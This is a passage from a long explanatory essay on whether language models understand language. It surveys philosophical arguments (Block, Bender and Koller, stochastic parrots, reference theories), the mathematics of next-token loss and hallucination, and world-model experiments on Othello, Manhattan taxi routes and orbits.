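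Block says that this machine can respond sensibly to anything a user types, but that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its responses also matters. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Block excludes only processes like the machine's, so he would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours.

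The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. By Block's rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. Someone could amend the claim to require sensible responses without storing or searching through so many possibilities, but that would concede his point that the inner process matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* responds differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

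Block's argument works against anyone who defines intelligence as sensible conversation for an hour. It gives much less reason to think that real chatbots lack intelligence, because his figures also imply that they can't work by looking up stored replies. There are too many possible phrases to collect, even short ones. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, reports that Google found no instance of the words "tickled an echidna" on the internet. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

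A more plausible worry, they explain, is that models interpolate, meaning they may combine patterns from familiar examples well enough to handle similar cases but fail on really different ones. Tests on unfamiliar cases can settle whether models do this, but Block's argument can't.

### An octopus on the line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) base their argument on what a language model learns from. They call the marks or sounds of language "form". They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use it to convey. Understanding, in their account, is working out i from e. In "Open the window!", e is the words and i is a request about an actual window.

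In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes excellent at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer, because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to.

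The argument has three premises.

1. Meaning connects language to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text sees nothing but form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the connection.

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Unlike Searle, they expect the lack of meaning to show in behaviour. When they gave GPT-2 a plea for help with a bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A commenter on the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that they also said no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only on text and released the same year as their paper, could do such sums.

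The weak premise is that form contains too little information. What people write depends on what the world is like. They write that three plus five equals eight because it does, and accounts of bear attacks mention what worked. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model trains on the writing of millions, including zoologists and people who make rope. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that has never seen a coconut can also find general patterns that apply to new messages, just as a formula applies to times that nobody has measured.

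The argument still partly holds, because a system trained only on text could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however well it described one. But Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training also includes photographs paired with words, or texts that people have labelled to show how they are related. Many chatbots are now trained on images, and post-training adds human judgements about which answers are good. The argument therefore applies most clearly to a base model trained only on text, which is not what most people use.

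### Stochastic parrots and the redescription fallacy

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this criticism its most famous name. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning".

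Bender, Gebru and colleagues start from how people communicate. Speakers have intentions, and speakers and listeners each keep track of what the other knows and believes. A language model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so they conclude that its text expresses no intent and rests on no model of the world or of the reader's mind. They argue that any meaning readers find in the text is an illusion that comes from the readers' own skill at interpreting language.

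There is good evidence that readers sometimes see meaning where there is none. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for words such as "father" and answered with stock phrases, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of understanding, but this does not show that a language model's output has no meaning.

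Inferring from a model's training that it lacks a world model is harder to defend. This comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a network trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. A pocket calculator can be accurately described as lighting up segments of a display, but it also adds. Similarly, a network might predict the next token of a sum by adding or by recalling a similar sum, and "it predicts tokens" is true in both cases.

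Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems without any training aimed at those tasks. How surprising this is depends on the training data. If the data includes thousands of chess games, it is not very mysterious that the model can suggest plausible moves.

The training data and objective limit what a network can learn, so an argument from training is not always a fallacy. Bender and Koller at least identify some information that they think is missing, so a critic can answer them by showing that it is present. Anyone who claims that no language model has a model of the world needs to identify missing information in the same way or examine the trained network.

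*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the parrot criticism "philosophically undead" because it is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others. The criticism's point about responsibility holds up. Bender, Gebru and colleagues distinguish real communicative intent from controlled text generation by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A doctor who carelessly tells a patient that a drug is safe can lose their licence, but a chatbot that produces the same sentence faces no such penalty, whatever is going on inside it.

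### Predicting the murderer's name

The main argument on the other side is that some words are too hard to predict without understanding the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known example in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. On the last page of a long detective novel full of characters and clues, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the murderer, and the next word is the murderer's name. Sutskever argued that a system has to have followed the plot to predict that name.

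Williamson makes the same point with two passages. The first is the opening of a 1909 children's book on algebra, which gives so little context that predicting a missing word is a statistical guess. Most people picture the task this way. The second is a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* with one symbol hidden. A mathematician can tell from the paragraph that the symbol must stand for a point, but not which point. Someone who knows some geometry and reads the previous page can be almost certain which one it is. Williamson concludes that if a system is very good at predicting the next token, "it necessarily has some sort of understanding".

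The argument's first premise is that some tokens can be predicted only by working out what the text describes. The second is that the system reliably predicts those tokens. If both are true, the system has worked out what the text describes. The argument is valid, but it is hard to show that the premises are true of a particular model.

Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that predicting the murderer's name necessarily requires understanding. It could print the name because somebody had stored the novel in it. A real machine couldn't store every possible novel, but it could store this one. Hartshorne's textbook is famous, and summaries of popular detective stories are common online, so a fair test would use an unpublished novel or a new proof. A model might also rely on conventions of the genre, such as making the murderer somebody the reader has no reason to suspect. Even a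 random guess among six suspects would be right one time in six.

A model can have a low average loss and still fail on the tokens that Sutskever's argument depends on. Suppose it follows none of the clues and gives each of the six suspects an equal probability. Its loss on the culprit's name is −ln(1/6), or about 1.8, while a perfect reader's would be close to zero. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.00002 per token, too little to notice in the model's overall score.

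The argument refutes the idea that prediction is too shallow a task to require understanding, because predicting text can be as hard as anything people write about. But finding out how much of that difficulty a given model has mastered requires testing it on the tokens that are hard to predict.

### Words that refer through other people

Bender and Koller's worry has an older form, the grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because the dictionary defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. A model trained on text alone seems to have the same problem.

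One reply draws on a theory of names that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. They held that a name refers to someone through a chain of uses that leads back to when that person was first given the name, so a speaker can refer to someone while knowing very little about them. A pupil who thinks Napoleon was a Russian general still refers to Napoleon, and has a false belief about him. Millière and Buckner describe how Mandelkern and Linzen extend this theory to language models. A model's words come from text by people who belong to the chain, so they can refer too, provided that the model counts as part of the same linguistic community.

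Putnam also gave an example that might seem to count against this, retold in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). An ant crawling across sand leaves a trail that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of him. But the trail has no connection with Churchill, whereas a model produces the word "Churchill" because people wrote about him.

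Kripke's own theory creates a more serious difficulty. It requires a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same person as before, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch, in Millière and Buckner's survey, argues that the design of language models substitutes for this intention, since developers build them to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on reference. Neither proposal easily explains names that a model invents, such as names for the parts of a picture it has drawn out of typed characters, because no earlier writer used those names for those parts. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting the model with the necessary intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

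If the theory of inherited reference is correct, a model's sentences are not meaningless strings, as critics charge. But this doesn't establish that the model understands them, because a sentence can have a meaning that its producer doesn't grasp. For example, a photocopier understands nothing, yet its copy of a letter about Napoleon is also about Napoleon.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, and that text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists. Millière and Buckner reply that it is unclear whether a model's statistical associations amount to the right relations, such as one statement following from another, or only resemble them.

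### Bodies and experience

Some people think that understanding requires contact with the world through a body. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that when someone says "It's raining," we assume they have felt rain and perhaps regretted forgetting an umbrella. On this argument, ChatGPT does not genuinely understand because it is not embedded in the world in the right way.

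But geologists understand the Earth's core, which nobody has touched. Someone who thinks understanding requires contact can answer that geologists have felt heat and weight, and that their understanding builds on such experiences. This is reasonable, but it weakens the requirement from contact with the thing itself to contact with something relevant. A system with cameras and other sensors might meet that weaker requirement.

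Mollo and Millière, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, think that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. In their view, what an internal state represents depends on its function. If a frog's brain has a state whose function is to detect flies, that state represents a fly even when a bee triggers it, so it can be mistaken. Learning can similarly give functions to a network's states. Next-token prediction seems to select states only for tracking text, but post-training can select them for helping to produce factually accurate answers. A weakness of this proposal is that human raters reward answers that seem accurate to them, so some states may acquire the function of satisfying the raters.

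A similar argument is that language models don't understand because understanding requires conscious experience and they have none. Chen and colleagues give an example that supports the first premise. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth but grasp it much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. They also suggest that the Chinese room is appealing partly because speaking Chinese presumably feels different from following a rulebook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

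We can't easily check whether language models lack experience, because there is no widely accepted way to measure consciousness. It is plausible that understanding grief requires conscious experience, but much less plausible that understanding how two drugs interact does. Even in people, feeling that they understand something is an unreliable sign that they do.

### Facts and the word "understand"

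We can test whether a dispute over understanding is about facts by banning the word "understand" and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Defenders and critics of Block's machine agree on what it would print and how it would find each line, so without the words "intelligent" and "understand" they have almost nothing left to argue about.

Searle would object to treating his case this way. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and rates his own German below his French, but insists that the computer's understanding "is zero". If he means that the computer has no conscious grasp of the story, there may be a fact about that, but nobody knows how to establish it. If he means something else, it is hard to say how his expectations would differ from his critics'.

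Bender and Koller's dispute with their critics is partly factual, since they expected a system trained on form to fail when A needed help with the bear. They also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translation. They concede that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they take that position, no success at translation can count against them, and the disagreement is about what "understanding" means.

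Sutskever's claim about the detective novel is entirely empirical. Researchers could test it by giving a model an unpublished novel, then changing one clue so that a different suspect is guilty and checking whether the predicted name changes. Someone who wouldn't call a correct prediction "understanding" would still have to accept the result.

The choice of word can affect what people do. If a company says that its chatbot "understands" medicine, a pharmacist may trust its answer about two drugs for a patient with a rare kidney disease. The pharmacist needs to know whether the answer is right for that patient, so it matters a great deal whether the chatbot is interpolating from data on patients with healthy kidneys, but not whether it has ever felt ill.

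## What the mathematics says a good predictor must learn

The loss that training reduces determines much of what a perfect predictor would have to learn.

### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that after some opening phrase, writers continue with "rain" 70% of the time and "sun" 30%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61. One that gives each word 50% has an expected loss of 0.69, and an overconfident one that gives "rain" 90% has 0.76. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the expected loss always splits into two parts:

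−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, the entropy H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The second, the divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Because ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The same holds for whole texts, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by matching the true probabilities in every context that occurs.

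The loss of real models stays above the entropy. Williamson gives the usual empirical formula, in which the gap is the sum of one amount that shrinks as the network grows and another that shrinks as the training text grows. Neither amount reaches zero, and post-training then optimises for things other than this loss. The "true" probabilities describe what people write, whether or not it is correct. The result concerns only the probabilities a model gives, so a large enough look-up table would also satisfy it.

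### Hidden causes of later text

The next token often depends on something the text doesn't state, such as the cards a poker player holds. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely, and a player raises 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% of the time with a weak one. The best forecast of a raise is 50%. After one raise, the chance that the hand is strong goes up to 80%, so the best forecast of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A predictor that ignored the first raise would have a higher loss. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of networks trained on poker records, gives the general rule that the ideal forecast averages the forecasts for all possible hands, weighted by how likely each hand is.

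The argument extends to any hidden state. If two histories make different continuations likely, a perfect predictor's forecasts after them must differ at some point, because its token probabilities multiply to give the probability of every possible continuation. The predictor therefore has to keep, or be able to recompute, whatever distinguishes the two histories. It can ignore anything that never affects later text.

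The mathematics does not determine how a network stores this information. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep only a running summary. Both kinds of network reached the lowest possible loss on random walks across a grid, but only the transformers represented the walker's situation as a separate stage of the calculation.

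### A walker on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler hidden state: a walker's position on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, stays or moves right, choosing at random among the moves available. It cannot go left from 1 or right from 5. The text records only the moves, but a reader can work out the position by starting at 1, adding the moves right and subtracting the moves left.

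| Position now | Moves allowed now | Moves allowed after one step left | Moves allowed after one step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Left, stay, right | Stay, right | Left, stay, right |
| 3 | Left, stay, right | Left, stay, right | Left, stay, right |
| 4 | Left, stay, right | Left, stay, right | Left, stay |

At positions 2, 3 and 4, each move has a probability of 1/3. A system that had to predict only the next move could treat all three positions as one without losing accuracy.

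The difference between positions 2 and 4 matters one step later. If the walker goes left from 2, it reaches the end of the line and cannot go left again, while from 4 it reaches 3 and can. A predictor that had treated 2 and 4 as equally likely would now give another "left" a probability of 1/6, when the true value is either 0 or 1/3. On average, its loss on this move would be about 0.13 above the minimum.

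A network that has to forecast the second move before seeing the first cannot merge any of the positions, because the chance that the second move is "left" is 2/9 from position 2, 1/3 from position 3 and 7/18 from position 4. Some developers train networks to predict several tokens ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) points to a possible drawback: if two histories share a later token, training on one can make the network more confident of the other's next token, even when the next tokens differ.

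Ordinary training scores a network only on predicting the next token, but it does so at every point in the sequence, including after the step left. To minimise the total loss, the network must therefore eventually distinguish 2 from 4. A recurrent network has to carry the distinction in its summary, while a transformer can look back over the recorded moves and count them when the position starts to matter. Vafa and colleagues suspected that trained networks tend to merge positions with the same allowed moves, and their measurements on this small world suggest that they do.

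### Features with no immediate use

Networks often compute such distinctions before they need them. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, investigate why. They call a feature useless at some point in a text if an ideal predictor of the next token could do without it there. While the walker is at 2, the difference between 2 and 4 is useless in this sense. Rofin and colleagues trace the training signal that produces a feature to three sources:

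- Direct learning, in which the feature helps to predict the very next token.
- Pre-caching, in which later points in the text use the feature through attention, so errors in later predictions adjust the weights that compute it now.
- Circuit sharing, which occurs because a transformer uses the same weights at every point, so a feature that is useful at one point gets computed at others too.

From the last two, a network can learn to distinguish 2 from 4 while the walker is still there. To see how much pre-caching matters, the researchers blocked it in small networks trained on children's stories. The average loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, roughly like going from guessing among 13 equally likely tokens to guessing among 27. The networks still learned simple grammar, such as parts of speech.

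The team also studied Othello, a board game in which the pieces on the board determine the legal moves. Their network represented even the squares that did not affect the next move, but less accurately than the others. For those squares, direct learning made no measurable contribution, but the other two sources did. Next-token training can thus teach a network more about a hidden state than predicting the next token requires, but the extra knowledge may be less reliable.

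### Recovering entailment from word probabilities

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that text alone can contain one important part of meaning, entailment. Bender and Koller's octopus argument assumed that text alone contains too little information to recover meaning. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

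Their first theorem imagines writers who choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences they believe. In their text, x entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) = p(x followed by x)

If a sentence x entails a sentence y, anyone who believes x also believes y, so after writing x they are as likely to write y as to repeat x. If some of the people who believe x don't believe y, the pair "x, y" is rarer than "x, x". Someone with the exact probabilities of these pairs could therefore work out which sentences entail which without knowing what the sentences mean.

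Real writers don't choose sentences that way. The second theorem assumes that they try to be informative and brief, and that a reader learns nothing from hearing something twice. The test for entailment becomes

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

Both theorems require exact probabilities for strange texts, such as the same sentence written twice. Merrill and colleagues estimated that getting these probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, and 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A neural network can estimate the probability of text it has never seen, but a low average loss does not guarantee good estimates for repeated sentences, which are too rare to affect the average much. The researchers later added that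 the second test can also misclassify a near-contradiction as an entailment.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the second test on real language models. It detected entailment better than chance, and models that predicted text better generally did better on it. But on broad collections of sentences, the models gave entailed sentences a relatively high probability, where the theory predicted a low one. People are more redundant than the theory assumes, because they repeat themselves for emphasis and summarize what they have said. One reviewer, for example, described watery, salty oysters and then wrote, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

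The theorem's assumption about writers is therefore false, but its broader claim that word probabilities carry information about entailment has held up. This weakens Bender and Koller's argument where it concerns relations between sentences.

### Facts that appear only once

If the training text contained no errors, a model that matched the true probabilities would never state a falsehood. But no model can learn those probabilities from limited text if they depend on facts that follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example.

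Their proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays don't appear at all. A base model imitates writers who knew the dates, so it gives a date for these people too, and the date is almost always wrong.

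Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means the difference between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a fairly high probability and how often those statements occur in the training text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training statements and 18% for 100 million.

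Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it rates highly, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss. OpenAI's measurements support this, since the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

The other assumptions are less realistic. The theorem requires each question to have one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. Birthdays nearly meet these conditions, but the effects of a drug don't, because they follow patterns that a model can learn. The theorem also assumes training text without errors, and real errors would probably make hallucination more common. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier proof, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and points out that one version of its bound guarantees nothing once the training text is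 too large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, since a program that consults a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" makes nothing up. Post-training could teach chatbots to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only improve the score. The theorem gives reason to expect errors on obscure details, such as the court citations that chatbots have invented.

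### Observing and intervening

Even a perfect predictor can be wrong about what an action would do. Suppose a weather log shows that a storm follows a low barometer reading 80% of the time and a high reading 10% of the time, and that the two readings are equally common. An ideal predictor trained on the log correctly puts the chance of a storm after a low reading at 80%. But if someone forces the needle low without regard to the weather, the air pressure doesn't change, so the chance of a storm stays at the overall average, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

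A longer log would not help, because the log could look exactly the same in a world where low barometer readings cause storms. The same predictor would be ideal in that world, but forcing the needle low there would raise the chance of a storm to 80%. The loss depends only on the log, so training cannot favour the right theory over the wrong one. Hospital records pose the same problem when doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, because the drug can then appear to cause deaths.

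Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that language models nevertheless learn causal structure. Their training text covers so many contexts that they can learn which changes in wording affect what follows, much as an experimenter varies one condition at a time. Text, unlike the weather log, can also record interventions. If enough writers described forcing a needle and the weather that followed, estimating the chance of a storm after someone forces the needle low would be an ordinary prediction task, and the right answer would be 45%. But unlike an experimenter, a language model can't choose what to vary and has only the variations that writers recorded. Where the text doesn't cover an intervention, even indirectly, a difference between contexts may still reflect a hidden cause.

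### Agents that can reach many goals

Agents intervene, and to succeed they must know what their actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

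The proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, a robot pushes a stiff door, and someone wants to know how often a push opens it. They let the robot choose between two goals, which are that the door opens on more than 30 of 100 pushes or that it opens on 30 at most. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. Repeating the offer with other numbers reveals the number at which its choice switches, and that number gives the probability. The method uses only the robot's choices, so it works whatever kind of network the robot has.

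Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction f below that of the best possible agent. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and f = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if n is 51 and 0.011 if n is 5,001. For rare events, the limit on the error can be larger than the probability itself. If a fault occurs once in a thousand times, the limit at 51 steps is about 0.007, nearly seven times the fault's probability, so a competent agent could treat the fault as impossible.

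A second theorem shows that agents whose goals concern only the result of their next action can perform perfectly without containing any information about these probabilities. Someone can know which of two doors opens more often without knowing how often either opens. As with the walker, an agent must learn more only when its goals or predictions reach further ahead.

Both theorems assume a world with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. They also assume that the rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Today's agents work under different conditions. A coding agent, for example, sees only some of the relevant files, uses software that other people update, and may delete something it cannot restore. It also fails completely at some goals, which violates the first theorem's assumption about success. Richens and colleagues tested agents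 that failed at some goals but did well on average in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, and could still extract an accurate model from them. They leave open what an agent would have to learn in a world it can only partly see.

The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. The information may not include every cause. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be ideal at reaching goals without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. For example, an agent that could only decide whether to carry an umbrella wouldn't have to know that moving a barometer's needle doesn't bring a storm, but an agent that could move the needle would.

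## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

Theorems about ideal predictors don't establish what a real network learns from limited data. To find out, researchers use the rules of a small artificial world, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, to generate millions of sequences, such as lists of moves. They train a network to predict the next item in each sequence, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. They then test how much the network has learned about that world.

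Testing whether the predicted moves are legal is not enough, because on the line of five positions a system could predict the next move perfectly while treating three of the positions as one. Researchers therefore also look inside networks and test them on situations and tasks that the training did not include.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares all over the board.

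Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, they trained another one without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

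The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the transformer's internal activity whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. Probes trained on a transformer with random weights misclassified about 26%, so most of the information came from the transformer's training.

To test whether the transformer used the board to predict moves, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the calculation continue. The predictions fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, which the training games cannot have contained.

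These first probes had to be fairly complex because linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, did badly at telling black from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes reach 99.6% accuracy if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. This format makes sense for predicting moves because the rules are then the same for both players. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't express that combination. With the new labels, they could flip a disc by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer.

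The network's internal board explains only part of what it does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the network can find the legal moves by a simpler method. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

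In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 3% to 6%. Prior training on ordinary language often made the results worse.

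Yuan and Søgaard replaced probes with a measure of how closely the models' internal activity matched after a rotation lined up one model with another. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. This seems to be weaker evidence for a learned board than the earlier work, though they regard it as stronger. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so it is doubtful that the models shared an accurate board. Matching activity also doesn't show that a model uses what it represents, which the edits did show.

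### Two sets of rules in one network

A general language model learns from text about many subjects with different rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied a small version of this by training networks on mixtures of two games. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, so the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

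The network represented the board in mostly the same way for both games. When Chawla and colleagues edited its representation of the variant's board using directions they had found for ordinary Othello, the edits worked almost as well as those made with the variant's own directions. A small part of the network, mainly in the fourth and fifth of its eight layers, tracked which rules applied. Before any move revealed which game was being played, the network divided its probability about evenly between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the variant. By adjusting that part, the researchers could cut the share for ordinary Othello from 48% to 1%, or raise it to 68%.

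In another mixture, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The network's internal representations of the two boards looked unrelated, but a single rotation in each layer made them match almost perfectly. The network had apparently learned one structure for both games.

Whether a network tracks two boards depends on how often training requires both. A third game deleted trapped discs and allowed many moves that ordinary Othello forbids, so its games soon became recognisable. Of 20 million random training games, only about 19 would still fit both sets of rules after ten moves, so training almost never required the network to track both boards. On sequences that fit both, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the other game's board with only 67%.

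### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the streets of Manhattan as their world. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them, written as compass directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on the shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets.

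Both networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of tests on pairs of places that were not in its training data.

The researchers then tested the networks on pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same onward journeys are possible after both routes, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. The test is severe because a pair fails if any of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that the network rates as plausible after one route but gives a probability of less than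 1% after the other. The test routes also wandered at random, unlike any route in the first network's training data.

To reconstruct the map implied by a network's directions, the researchers started with the real intersections and added streets to fit its routes, using a false street only when no real one would fit. The map from the network trained on random walks contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

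The researchers tested how well the networks handled detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one, so that it had to find a new way to the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each step reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the chance was 50%. Its impossible map was therefore good enough for many detours, though it would be useless as a printed map.

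Networks trained on Othello showed a similar contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested the original network, trained on random games, and another that Li and colleagues had trained on about 140,000 championship games. For openings that reach the same board, the random-game network scored 0.98 and the championship network 0.00. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with other legal ones, the championship network completed only 66% of games without an illegal move. Experts avoid bad positions, so their games contain little information about what happens there. Most writing also comes from people with purposes, who leave a great deal unsaid, and in that respect the text used to train language models is more like championship games than random ones.

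### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples and the Moon:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In the 2025 study that included the walker on a line, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation.

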